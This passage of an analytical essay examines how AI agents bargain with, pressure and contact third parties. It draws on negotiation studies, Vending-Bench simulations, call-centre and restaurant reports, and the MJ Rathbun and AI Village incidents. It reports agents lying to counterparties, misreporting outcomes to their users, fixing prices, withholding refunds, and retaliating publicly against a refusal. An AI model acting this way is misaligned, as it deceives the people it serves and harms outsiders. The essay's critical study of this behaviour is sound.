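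In Berman's example of similar pressure at work, someone buys four boxes of Girl Scout cookies from a colleague, at $4 a box, because refusing might harm his reputation. He would rather the colleague had never mentioned them, but nobody has threatened him. Kiener reports that philosophers disagree about whether strong family expectations can coerce someone into donating a kidney. Lending a van is a much smaller matter, but Tom may also say yes mainly because saying no is awkward.

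People plead with their friends, and there is often nothing wrong with it. Asking again is embarrassing, so if she does it herself, Tom can tell that the van matters to her. He learns much less from a third message from her agent, because she may not know the agent sent it. The case for a tireless advocate doesn't give the agent a reason to continue either, since Tom has nothing that belongs to her. If she still wants the van after he has refused, she should ask him herself.

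## Whether agents apply improper pressure, and whether it works

The agent in the gym case is hypothetical, and so far its behavior has been chosen to suit the example. Real agents run on AI models that have their own tendencies. Researchers have begun to measure whether those models mislead or pressure the other side without being told to, and whether doing so gets them better terms. In almost all of this work, another AI model plays the counterparty, so the results are fairly informative about how agents behave but much less so about how a human receptionist would respond.

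### Agents with and without a user at hand

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations to find out whether an agent bargains differently when its user stays involved. They used seven games and eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In some games the two sides negotiate a single price. For example, a seller needs at least $40 for an item and a buyer will pay up to $90. In others they divide several goods, such as food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Three of the games come from PrincipalBench, the loyalty test described earlier, but the study left out that test's instructions on strategy, some of which had allowed agents to make unsupported claims.

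In half of the negotiations, the agent received a written description of what its user wanted and then bargained alone. In the other half, it learned what she wanted by talking to her, could consult her privately between offers, and needed her consent to close a deal. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, played the user. The same model always played both agents, and the counterparty's agent never had a user to talk to.

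Agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. In the price games, any extra dollar an agent earns comes from the other side. The gain was about 36 per cent in the $40-to-$90 sale and close to zero in the two games about dividing several goods, where an agent also has to find trades that suit both sides. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 per cent, which could be chance.

These agents also held out longer, making an average of 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for agents without a user. They usually made smaller concessions too. Agents that opened with more extreme demands tended to earn more, with a typical correlation of 0.39 (1 would be a perfect correlation). All of this is ordinary hard bargaining and doesn't wrong the other side.

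### What the agents told the other side

Agents with a user presented flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17.4 per cent of runs, compared with 2.9 per cent for agents without one. For example, one user hoped for a certain figure but was willing to give it up, and she warned her agent not to make up a tougher limit. The agent still called the figure "non-negotiable" in its message to the other side.

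Pan and colleagues report this behaviour separately from misconduct because it can be a legitimate tactic. Many lawyers would agree, since the comment on Rule 4.1 tolerates bluffing about a client's lowest price. But the agent is still falsely claiming that a position is final, which counts against it under the four questions in the previous section. Anthropic's honesty standard for Claude also seems to rule this out.

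At least one of the three counted forms of misconduct occurred in 2.6 per cent of runs without a user and 5.5 per cent of runs with a user. Counting hardened preferences as well would raise the second figure to between 17 and 23 per cent, depending on how often they occurred in the same runs as the other misconduct.

Most of the counted misconduct was inaccurate statements about the negotiation, which rose from 1.7 to 3.6 per cent of runs. One agent told the counterparty that it had raised its offer by $1,000, when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. False urgency, such as a threat to turn to other buyers in a game that has none, rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. Offers of things outside the deal, such as guaranteed future work, rose from 0.7 to 1.1 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Many of the inaccurate statements look like confusion, but they can still mislead a seller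 who relies on them.

Misconduct rates varied widely between models. With a user present, Claude Haiku 4.5 committed misconduct toward the counterparty in 12.9 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 0.4 per cent, which was lower than its rate without a user. A provider's choice of model may therefore matter more to recipients than whether the user is paying attention. The eight models tested did not include the strongest from Anthropic or OpenAI at the time, and an agent built on one of those could behave better or worse.

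An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misconduct. One of the researchers checked its labels on 229 turns from 20 negotiations, and agreement was good. But misconduct occurs in only about one run in 20, so 20 negotiations can contain only a few examples of it. Negotiations with a user also ran longer, which gave the agents more chances to misbehave and the judge more chances to flag misconduct wrongly. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gap between the two conditions shrank from 2.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

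Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) also found differences between models in *Worse Together*, where several simulated users each had an agent and the agents shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and how often they did so varied considerably with the model and the task.

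### Users who leave it to the agent

The woman in the gym case typed one sentence and went back to her day, so she was less involved than the simulated user in the main experiment. Pan and colleagues also tested two less active users. One answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you", and the other gave proper instructions at the start and then used stock replies.

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the counterparty | Runs with misconduct toward the user |
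|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 2.6% | Not possible |
| Stock replies only | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Instructions at the start, then stock replies | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Involved throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

A user who contributed nothing got no better a deal than an agent working alone, but her agent still misled the other side more often. The researchers don't know why. One possible explanation was that agents learn a user's wishes less accurately from conversation than from a written description. They tested this on four of the models by giving the agent the full description as well as a user to talk to, but misconduct toward the other side stayed high, at 7.8 per cent.

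The last column matters to recipients because providers rely on user approval as a safeguard. Most of the misconduct toward users was misreporting, in which the agent misstated what had happened or left out an important alternative. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said. Another, working for a user who gave only stock replies, promised to make a counteroffer but accepted the other side's proposal, then blamed "the system". In a refund dispute, similar misreporting could lead a user to approve a complaint to a regulator over a refusal that never happened.

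Removing the final consent step cut misconduct toward the user from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent in the four-model test, perhaps partly because the agent then had fewer reports to make. Letting the user see the whole exchange with the counterparty did not reduce this misconduct. The users in the test were AI models with no other tasks, and a busy person would presumably check the transcript less carefully.

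### Whether misleading the other side paid

Improper pressure didn't work in these games. The correlation between an agent's misconduct and its own payout was close to zero for every kind of misconduct that Pan and colleagues counted. Having a user raised both payouts and misconduct, but the agents that misbehaved did not tend to earn more. Presenting a preference as a fixed limit barely helped either, with a correlation of 0.08.

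These results don't show that pressure fails. Most of the misconduct consisted of miscounting the other side's concession, which nobody would expect to benefit an agent. False urgency is more likely to help, but it occurred in only about 50 of the 5,600 negotiations with a fully involved user, too few to reveal a modest gain. The researchers also observed which agents misbehaved instead of randomly assigning some to do so. And the counterparty was the same model as the agent, with no queue at the desk and no supervisor.

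*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) also found that misleading the other side didn't help, this time in a different game. Two agents bargained over everyday goods such as rice or soap for up to six rounds. Each round, both agents named a price and sent a message, and they traded once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price. In some runs, one agent knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's.

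An AI judge scored the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side even against its own interests. An agent that kept quiet without misleading anyone would score 2. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they usually misled the other side without lying outright. In one run, a seller that could accept as little as $1.29 offered the goods at $1.95 and called this a fair price.

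The better-informed agents got the smaller share of the gain from a trade, although economic theory predicts that they would get most of it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit got 70 per cent of the gain. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious offers, and the informed agents gave way. The informed agents also sent misleading messages, but these did too little to move the price back.

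### Training an agent to make money

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that tends to come before a high reward. The reward was the agent's share of the gain from the trade, with nothing added for deception.

Training the buyer moved prices in its favour by about 45 per cent of the gap between the two sides' limits, while its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training the seller moved prices in the seller's favour by 35 or 47 per cent of the gap, depending on the method, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. With the more effective method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

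Anthropic saw a similar effect, mentioned earlier, when it trained the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills.

These results appear to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who found that misconduct earned nothing in their games. If lying doesn't earn money, it is odd that training an agent only to earn money should make it less honest. Lies may start to earn money once an agent tells them well, which training teaches it to do. Or the lies may contribute nothing, but reinforcement learning rewards a negotiation as a whole and so strengthens misleading habits that happen to accompany a good price.

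The second explanation has some support. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, its messages stayed about as bland as before, while its offers went past the other side's limit. An agent can make such offers without saying anything false, as Schelling's house buyer did. The training also made the agents worse at reaching deals, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the gain available to them. If the extra profit comes mainly from the offers, a provider could screen its agent's messages for lies and still leave the other side with a bad bargain.

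The experiment trained one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. A business that remembers who misled it might well make dishonesty less worthwhile. Such memory would restrain an agent less in the gym case, because the woman has already left and her agent may never deal with the gym again.

### A simulated year in the vending business

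The same question arises in *Vending-Bench*, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five such years. Some suppliers are adversarial, and deliveries can arrive late.

Claude Opus 4.6, tested in a simulation in February 2026, took advantage of customers and suppliers. Claude World reports that the model decided not to pay refunds over alleged product faults, and in its review of the year listed this as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", though it had bought from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40 per cent. In other negotiations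 the model quoted rival prices that appeared nowhere in the simulation.

In a version where several models compete, the same model organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. It also sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. The chocolate sales were honest, as far as the report shows, but they took advantage of buyers with few alternatives.

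Andon Labs ran another competition in the summer of 2026, between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others, and lied to suppliers.

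The supplier's 40 per cent price cut is the clearest case in these experiments of a lie that seems to have worked. But without a second run in which the model makes the same request honestly, it is unclear how much of the discount was due to the lie. Similarly, three models are too few for the summer result to show that the winner made its money through dishonesty. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks AI companies, says that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed.

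*Vending-Bench* shows that capable models will mislead suppliers and withhold refunds when their task is to make a business profitable. A personal agent's instructions, such as "get my money back", can be almost as narrow, though the task is much smaller than running a company for a year.

### Benchmarks that reward persistence

Researchers could measure how much an agent gains from a lie by replaying a negotiation with one sentence changed. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, used this method to measure the effect of disclosing the user's limit. Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 scenarios about matters such as refunds, medical bills, deposits and private sales. The counterparty follows a script in which its concessions depend on the agent's offers, the evidence the agent shares and any secrets the agent reveals. A simple rule-following agent got 70 per cent of the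 possible gain on average, but got nothing when Liu added a sentence disclosing the user's limit.

The script guarantees that last result because it makes the counterparty offer exactly the limit it has heard and then refuse to change that offer. A replay that tested lies would have the same problem, since its result would depend on how gullible the researcher had made the counterparty.

Liu's scores measure how well an agent meets its duties to its user. Across 17 open-weight models, agents reached the right outcome without breaching their main duties to the user in 6 to 75 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. Of the agreements reached, 48 per cent involved some breach, such as revealing a secret or accepting terms without the approval the user required. Liu also wrote a procedure for detecting false claims made to the counterparty, but the published scores don't use it, so a model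 could lie to a landlord about the state of a flat without lowering its score.

The test also rewards persistence. In some scenarios, a company says its offer is final and there is nobody to appeal to, when in fact there is. The agent does better if it escalates anyway. In the matching scenarios with private individuals, such as a roommate or someone selling a bicycle, the person is bluffing about the offer being final and gives way after two firm rejections.

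The case for a tireless advocate supports an agent that escalates past a company's false claim. The scenarios with individuals are more worrying. Agents trained on them could learn that a private person's "final offer" means she will give in if they refuse twice more, which would be a poor lesson for dealing with Tom over his van.

Liu's scenarios do reward some restraint. In a tenth of them no acceptable deal exists, and the agent succeeds only by walking away. The counterparty also leaves if the agent keeps making demands far beyond what the counterparty could accept, so a rule-based agent that never conceded lost its counterparty in 97 per cent of scenarios. But Liu chose the point at which the counterparty leaves, so this figure doesn't show how much a real landlord would tolerate.

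### Telling an agent to be tough

The experiments closest to ordinary life come from Anthropic, which had its employees trade real belongings through agents. In *Project Deal* (2026), run in December 2025, 69 people in Anthropic's San Francisco office each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then haggled on the company's chat system without checking back with their users. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to hand over the goods.

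Some people asked for a tough agent, including one who told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted his colleagues to think he was nice. Toughness made no clear difference to sales or prices. Items from aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell, which could easily be chance. They sold for about $6 more, but mainly because their owners had asked for higher prices. Aggressive buyers paid about 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

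With so few people, an effect large enough to matter could have gone unnoticed. The figures for buyers, for example, don't rule out a saving of $3 on items that cost $20 on average. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for a tough agent may have differed from the others in what they owned or wanted. And Anthropic didn't set out to make the market competitive, so the agents may have bargained more gently than a customer pursuing a cable company would.

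The choice of model had a clearer effect. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research only. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. On average, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so these differences are sizeable. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when the seller's agent was Haiku and $65 when it was Opus.

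Few participants noticed the difference between the deals the two models made. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku.

Using a better negotiator to get a good price isn't extraction. But if recipients can't tell when a stronger agent has out-negotiated them, their complaints will be a poor guide to how much agents take from them. A small seller on a second-hand site who loses a few dollars on each sale may conclude that prices have fallen.

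In *Project Deal*, an agent also told a small untruth without being asked to. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, it apologised to the other agent for its slow reply and said it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into the role of a person chatting online. The excuse did no harm there, but a receptionist who heard something similar on the phone could reasonably think she was talking to the customer.

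A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees in six offices trade books through their agents. The researchers then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected the agents' results more than the instructions did. This comparison is cleaner than the earlier one because the researchers themselves changed the instructions.

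The agents in *Project Swap* often misjudged what people wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its user's 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An agent that bargains hard on so little information may press someone for something its user doesn't much want. In a refund dispute the user's goal is clearer, but the agent may still not know whether she cares enough about $60 to want it to argue with a manager.

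### How people respond to an agent's pressure

All of these experiments used AI models or scripts as counterparties, even when the goods belonged to real people. Better evidence on human responses comes from an Anthropic experiment with 50 professional data analysts, described in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Each analyst used an AI agent to advise a fictional farming cooperative and made four choices between two reasonable methods. A coin toss decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent could not mislead the analyst.

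The analysts took the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent without its influence. Analysts who had already stated the opposite view changed their minds in 60 per cent of cases. When explaining their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned where the arguments came from.

So an honest agent that keeps arguing for one option can strongly influence experts' choices. But these experts were the agent's users and had reason to trust it, either method was defensible, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. A gym manager who knows that a customer's agent is seeking a refund that would cost the gym $60 would probably resist more, though nobody has measured how much.

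### The missing test of attrition

None of these experiments tests repeated contact with a real person who has already said no, which is the conduct that worries recipients most. *Used Car Salesbots?* stops after six rounds, and SovereignNegotiation-Bench after ten turns. *Vending-Bench* covers a year, but its suppliers are simulated. In the games that Pan and colleagues used, both sides normally lose if they fail to agree, so each has a reason to keep talking, whereas a gym that owes the user nothing can end the conversation without losing anything.

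A better test could use the gym case. Researchers would give an agent the contract from version A or version B and the instruction "get my money back". They would hire people to answer as gym staff for three weeks, who would refuse at first but could grant a refund whenever they liked. The researchers could measure how often the agent came back after a clear refusal, whether it stopped sooner in version B, and how much staff time each refund took. Randomly giving half of the agents a stopping rule would show the effect of persistence.

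Paid staff would know they were in a study, and their jobs would not depend on how they handled the queue at the desk. Testing the agents on unsuspecting businesses would be more realistic but would impose the burden the researchers want to measure. Providers may already have much of the information in their records of past calls and emails. Without contacting anyone, they could work out how often their agents try again after a refusal and how often the next attempt succeeds.

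## What recipients have met so far

Until providers open those records, most evidence about real recipients comes from call-centre workers, restaurant owners and a few others who have described their dealings with agents. Their accounts show fairly clearly what a troublesome agent is like, but are a poor guide to how many people have met one.

### A caller that stays on the line

In autumn 2026, Business Insider interviewed a woman who handles claims for an insurance company in California. The Greek site Newmoney retold her story in two articles. She takes calls from the same AI agent, which works for an accident law firm, several times a shift. A claim needs details such as whether the airbags went off, whether the driver was working for Uber and which repair shop the customer prefers. The agent grows more insistent as the call goes on. It repeats that it has already said it doesn't know,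 then asks to stay on the line until a colleague joins, but no colleague ever joins the call.

(In one of the articles the agent asks the questions, and in the other the worker does. The second version seems likelier, since it is the insurer that needs to know about the repair shop.)

The insurer she works for makes these calls worse. Staff must stay on the line for as long as the agent keeps responding, which can be about five minutes, according to Newmoney. The insurer also scores staff on empathy with an AI system, which can mark her down for being unhelpful to the agent. She often corrects the scores by hand, because she doesn't think she should have to treat software like a person. The law firm's agent takes up her time, but the insurer set the rule about staying on the line and chose the scoring, and it could change both.

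The story is weaker evidence of attrition than it first appears. The agent works for a business rather than a consumer, and several calls in one shift may be about different clients. Nothing in the story suggests the agent was repeating a request the insurer had refused.

A second worker, who tries to keep customers from leaving a large credit card company, told Business Insider that calls from agents were still fairly rare. One recent caller asked her how it could reach a representative like her, and she suspects that such agents are mapping the phone system. Her employer doesn't let staff ask whether a caller is an AI, so unless the agent says so, she has to guess from the flat voice and the slight delay before each answer. Only the cardholder can cancel a card, so an agent can't cancel one however long it persists.

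TTEC, which runs call centres for other companies, began to notice odd-sounding callers about 18 months before the article. James Bednar, a vice-president there, said that most of its clients chose to keep serving them, with some caution. Many of the calls come from other businesses, such as small medical practices seeking an insurer's approval for a treatment, and those usually go smoothly. Consumers' own agents call less often, though their numbers are growing. Bednar said that even an agent used in good faith can cause trouble by holding the line for information or by repeatedly confirming the same booking.

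TTEC's systems detect some AI agents because the agents call from a number that doesn't match the one in the customer's file. Checking the number will become less useful as other products follow Grok Bot, which can now call from the user's own number.

### Two calls from the industry's side

In the 1to1 Media podcast *AI is calling. How do you answer?*, Bednar and a colleague, Alfredo Rizzo, described two calls. In the first, an agent phoned to settle a customer's loan. The employee suspected fraud, but the agent answered every identity question, and the two negotiated for 20 minutes. The agent got the amount reduced and kept the company from reporting the customer to credit bureaus. In the second, an employee grew wary halfway through and started to resist the agent's questions, so the agent asked for a supervisor.

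It isn't clear that either agent did anything wrong. A borrower may ask for better terms, and asking once for someone with more authority is fair. The staff were troubled because nobody had told them whether to deal with software at all. CX Today's *The Inversion* describes the same difficulty at a large US bank, where an employee took a call from an agent run by Kickoff, a debt advice service that represents more than a million consumers. This could well be the loan call from the podcast, since a TTEC executive tells this story too, so counting them as two cases would be unwise.

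TTEC has a commercial interest in these stories. Rizzo recalls that when clients hear about AI callers, they next ask what TTEC will do about it for them. TTEC Digital's *AI is calling* warns that bots escalate complaints "often faster and more persistently than humans". This is plausible, and TTEC could test it by comparing how often human and AI callers ask for a supervisor after a refusal.

### An agent told to be impatient

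Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025) is a better record of an agent applying pressure. After their bill went up by about $15 a month, the reporter spent roughly an hour cloning a voice and loading account details, and programmed the agent to be impatient.

The agent told the representative that new customers got unfairly good deals, repeatedly threatened to cancel, and made up lower prices from competitors. The representative explained that the company didn't match other firms' prices and had no better offer. When the agent asked for a transfer to someone who could help, the reporter worried that it might actually cancel the service and ended the call after five minutes, without a discount.

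The reporter had asked the agent to be impatient but doesn't mention asking it to invent prices. Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same thing in the vending simulation, and the reporter's call shows that this fault also occurs outside the laboratory. But one failed call is almost no evidence of whether such tactics work, particularly against a company with a fixed policy.

The reporter also listened in, cringed at the agent's tone and felt sorry for the person on the other end. A user who only reads a summary afterwards won't have that reaction. The hour of preparation has also mostly disappeared since 2025, because a Muse subscriber can now start a similar call by typing a sentence.

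### Hanging up

Some businesses hang up as soon as they recognise that an AI agent is calling. Inc. Russia reports that certain US companies refused to talk to Muse, which fits the Meta employee's complaint that their insurer kept hanging up. Under30CEO's *AI Phone Calls Go Mainstream as Meta Muse Dials Businesses* (2026) makes the general claim that plenty of businesses hang up on software, but gives no figure.

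A hang-up is hard to interpret because the person may be tired of AI callers, fear fraud, or work under a rule that only the account holder can discuss the account. Hanging up can also cost the business money, as in Under30CEO's example of a salon that hangs up on an agent trying to book a $200 appointment. Hang-ups therefore show that some recipients don't want agents to call, but not that the agents behaved badly.

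Refusing an agent may also lead its provider to try another way of reaching the recipient. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes an internal announcement that Meta had "added a human agent layer for calls to get completed". During that test, which Meta later withdrew, a business that had turned Muse away could then have received a call from a human contractor.

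Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers its phone himself from 11 each morning. According to The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*, which retells a Guardian report, he took a call from a nearly human voice that said it was an AI when he asked. He argued with it and told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it wouldn't argue back.

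Strauss didn't want the call, even though the agent seems to have been honest and polite. It is also unclear what his instruction achieved. The agent might drop that one errand, but an agent working for a different customer could call the next morning without knowing he had objected.

### Two hundred requests an hour

Restaurants also deal with agents that never speak to anyone. ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* reports that in September 2026 an Israeli venture capital investor asked Instinct to get him a table at a sought-after Manhattan steakhouse. The agent sent about 200 requests an hour to Resy, a reservation service, and checked every 0.4 seconds when new tables became available. Resy blocked the investor's account, and he found out only when he tried to book a dinner with his parents. The company later restored the account but told him it doesn't allow outside bots.

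This is the clearest report of a consumer's own agent overdoing a simple errand, and for once much of the harm fell on the user. The agent's requests went to computers, so they didn't take up a restaurant host's time. Other diners hoping for the same table stood to lose the most. The agent never contacted them, and they had no way to know they were competing with software.

Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, tried to book a San Francisco restaurant the moment it released its tables and saw a month of them go within about 90 seconds. He doubts that people clicking and typing could have booked them that fast. He may be right, but personal agents weren't necessarily responsible. Bots were grabbing tables long before personal agents existed, and a popular restaurant can attract thousands of people when it releases tables.

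Other problems come from carelessness rather than pressure. Amanda Signorelli, who co-owns the Golden Steer in New York, said that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and contain the most errors, such as a table for five when two people turn up. The restaurant then loses three seats it could have filled.

British restaurants have similar complaints. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that they were having difficulty with automated requests as Muse launched in the country in November. Jeremy King, who owns several London restaurants, told The Guardian that his were becoming "more analogue", and that a good table was now easier to get by phone. Phone bookings help his staff tell who is asking, at least until more agents phone, but they are less convenient for customers who would rather book online.

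### Complaints in seven paragraphs

Barmann also relays New York restaurant managers' accounts of complaints, given to the food site Grub Street. An executive at one restaurant group described emails in which customers announce a formal complaint and then write seven paragraphs about a wait for a table. The customers ask why it happened, how the restaurant will prevent it and what compensation it can offer. Customers who owe cancellation fees send several pages questioning whether the fees are legal.

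One customer got an apology but not the credit she wanted, according to ynet. Within minutes she sent another long email, but forgot to delete a chatbot's reply to her at the top. A diner in Brooklyn ate everything, left a 20 per cent tip and emailed five minutes later to demand a full refund.

These people used chatbots to write and, as far as the reports show, sent the messages themselves. A chatbot saves its user the work of writing a complaint, but the user still has to decide whether a wait for a table is worth complaining about, and whether to persist after each refusal. A personal agent can make those decisions too, so agents could have a larger effect than the restaurants have seen from easier writing.

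One executive guessed that chatbots write about half of the complaint letters she gets. Even if she is right, that doesn't show that she gets more letters than before. The difference matters for a small business. Suppose a restaurant gets 20 complaints a month and each takes two minutes to read, 40 minutes in all. If half of them grow to seven paragraphs and take six minutes each, the total doubles to 80 minutes, although nobody new has complained. If the number of complaints then rises to 30, half of them long, reading them takes two hours. A form with a word limit would deal with the extra length but not the extra complaints.

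Neither increase shows that the complaints are unfounded. Ombudsmen and tribunals are better placed to find out, because they record how each complaint ends. If cases doubled and the share upheld stayed the same, AI would have helped many more people with good claims, but if only the number upheld stayed the same, the extra cases would all have failed. It would still be hard to tell which letters a chatbot wrote. The executive recognises them by their style, so she would miss one that a customer had cut from seven paragraphs to two.

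Ashwin Deshmukh, who co-owns the Manhattan bistro Jean's, has noticed AI-written emails that try to play on staff's sympathy, for example by asking to change a booking for six because someone is dying. He doesn't prove the stories are false. But once anyone can produce a moving plea in seconds, staff have reason to trust such pleas less, and they may not believe a family with a real emergency.

Some restaurants now use AI to answer complaints, and card companies use automated systems to handle the disputes that reach them. Staff spend less time reading as a result, but a complaint about a meal can now go from the customer's agent to the restaurant's AI to the card company's system without any person deciding whether it is justified.

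### Contact that nobody ordered

In two well-known cases, agents imposed on strangers even though the people running them had apparently not asked them to. Both cases show how an agent can turn a broad aim into unwelcome contact, but neither involved a personal agent pursuing a refund.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to the project. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of guarding his territory. Shambaugh wrote on his own blog that the agent had tried to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. The agent later apologised.

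The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and denied telling it to write the post. The operator shared the agent's standing instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it believed it was right. An anonymous operator has an obvious motive to blame the software, so the denial deserves some caution. If the denial is true, a few lines about the agent's character were enough to make it respond to a routine refusal with a public attack.

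Shambaugh had the authority to accept the code, so the agent had at least found the right person. But he had no obligation to accept it, and the post penalized him for refusing. An embarrassed human newcomer might have decided against escalating that way.

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI models each get a computer and an email account and work on shared goals. Sage, the non-profit that runs it, reported that in autumn 2025 some of the agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Sage had asked them to reduce global poverty and, separately, to create a popular puzzle game. It had not asked for mass emails. Most of the messages contained errors or unfounded claims. Few reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

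At Christmas, Sage gave the agents the goal of performing random acts of kindness. One of them sent an unsolicited thank-you message to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, and he was furious. Sage then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

The message to Pike asked him for nothing, so it wasn't extraction, but it did use a stranger's attention for a goal that the operator had set and he had no part in. In both cases a person had left the agent free to decide whom to contact, much as the woman in the gym case did when she typed "get my money back". But the operators were running experiments and gave their agents more freedom than most products do. The cases also became famous because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary agents do such things.

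### What customers say they would do

Capacity, a company that sells customer service automation, surveyed 1,000 US consumers. ConsumerAffairs reports that 58 per cent said they would be somewhat or much more likely to push back after a business refused their request if they were using AI, and 20 per cent said they would escalate a problem sooner.

Capacity has a commercial interest in this result because its customers are businesses that may buy software to cope with more demanding callers. The survey also measures what people expect to do, and standing up to a company is harder than saying you would. Pushing back is not necessarily bad, either. About a third of appeals against denied insurance claims succeed, so an AI tool that encourages more patients to appeal probably does good.

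More worryingly, 44 per cent had seen AI give information that contradicted a company's representative or policy. The survey doesn't show which side was right. If the AI was wrong in many of those cases, some customers will press invalid claims in good faith, and representatives will spend longer explaining why the claims are invalid.

The survey appears to conflict with what call-centre staff report. In the survey, 35 per cent of people, and 49 per cent of those in the two youngest generations, had used an AI agent to handle a service request at least once. Yet the credit card worker rarely meets one, and TTEC sees relatively few from consumers. Some of the agents may have worked by chat or email, and some respondents may have counted a company's own chatbot as an agent. People who have tried an agent once may also still make nearly all their calls themselves.

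People were more cautious when asked what they would hand over. 14 per cent would trust an agent with a whole exchange, while 21 per cent would let it reach a human representative and then take over themselves. Another 26 per cent wouldn't delegate any of it. A user who takes over from the agent has to hear the refusal herself, so she feels some of the embarrassment that limits human callers. The users most likely to wear someone down are presumably among the 14 per cent, a group that may grow as the products improve.

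### Whether a recipient can object

A person who has had an unwelcome call needs a way to challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for one in 46 research papers and 17 other public documents about AI agents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. They recorded which features each document described clearly.

| Feature | What counted | Documents that showed it clearly |
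|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | The programs, files or websites the agent can use | 40 |
| Records | A history of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | Consequences for people other than the user | 30 |
| Checkpoints | A pause or review before an important action | 6 |
| Recovery | A way to undo or make up for an effect outside the system | 2 |
| Contestability | A way for someone to challenge an action and get a review or remedy | 1 |

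Nearly half of the documents acknowledged that agents affect outsiders, but only one clearly gave those outsiders a way to object. That document, a paper on designing AI systems so that people can challenge them, didn't describe a working agent. Another 28 documents mentioned something partly relevant, such as a feedback form that didn't explain who would review a complaint.

These numbers describe documents, not products. A company may have a good complaints procedure that its technical papers never mention, and there is little reason to discuss one in a research paper about how an agent uses a web browser. Shi and DiFranzo also chose detailed documents instead of a random sample, and one person did the main coding. The audit is reasonable evidence that developers explain what agents can do far more fully than how an outsider can respond, but it doesn't establish that outsiders usually have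 no remedy.

Shi and DiFranzo point out that an agent may keep a complete record of what it did, but the person affected often can't see the record or even learn that it exists. In one of their examples, an agent cancels travel for another passenger, who may not be told that software was involved and may have no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. A receptionist who wanted to report ten calls about the same $60 would be in a similar position, since the former member who wants the refund would be the person best able to tell her whose agent had called.

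## What the law already limits

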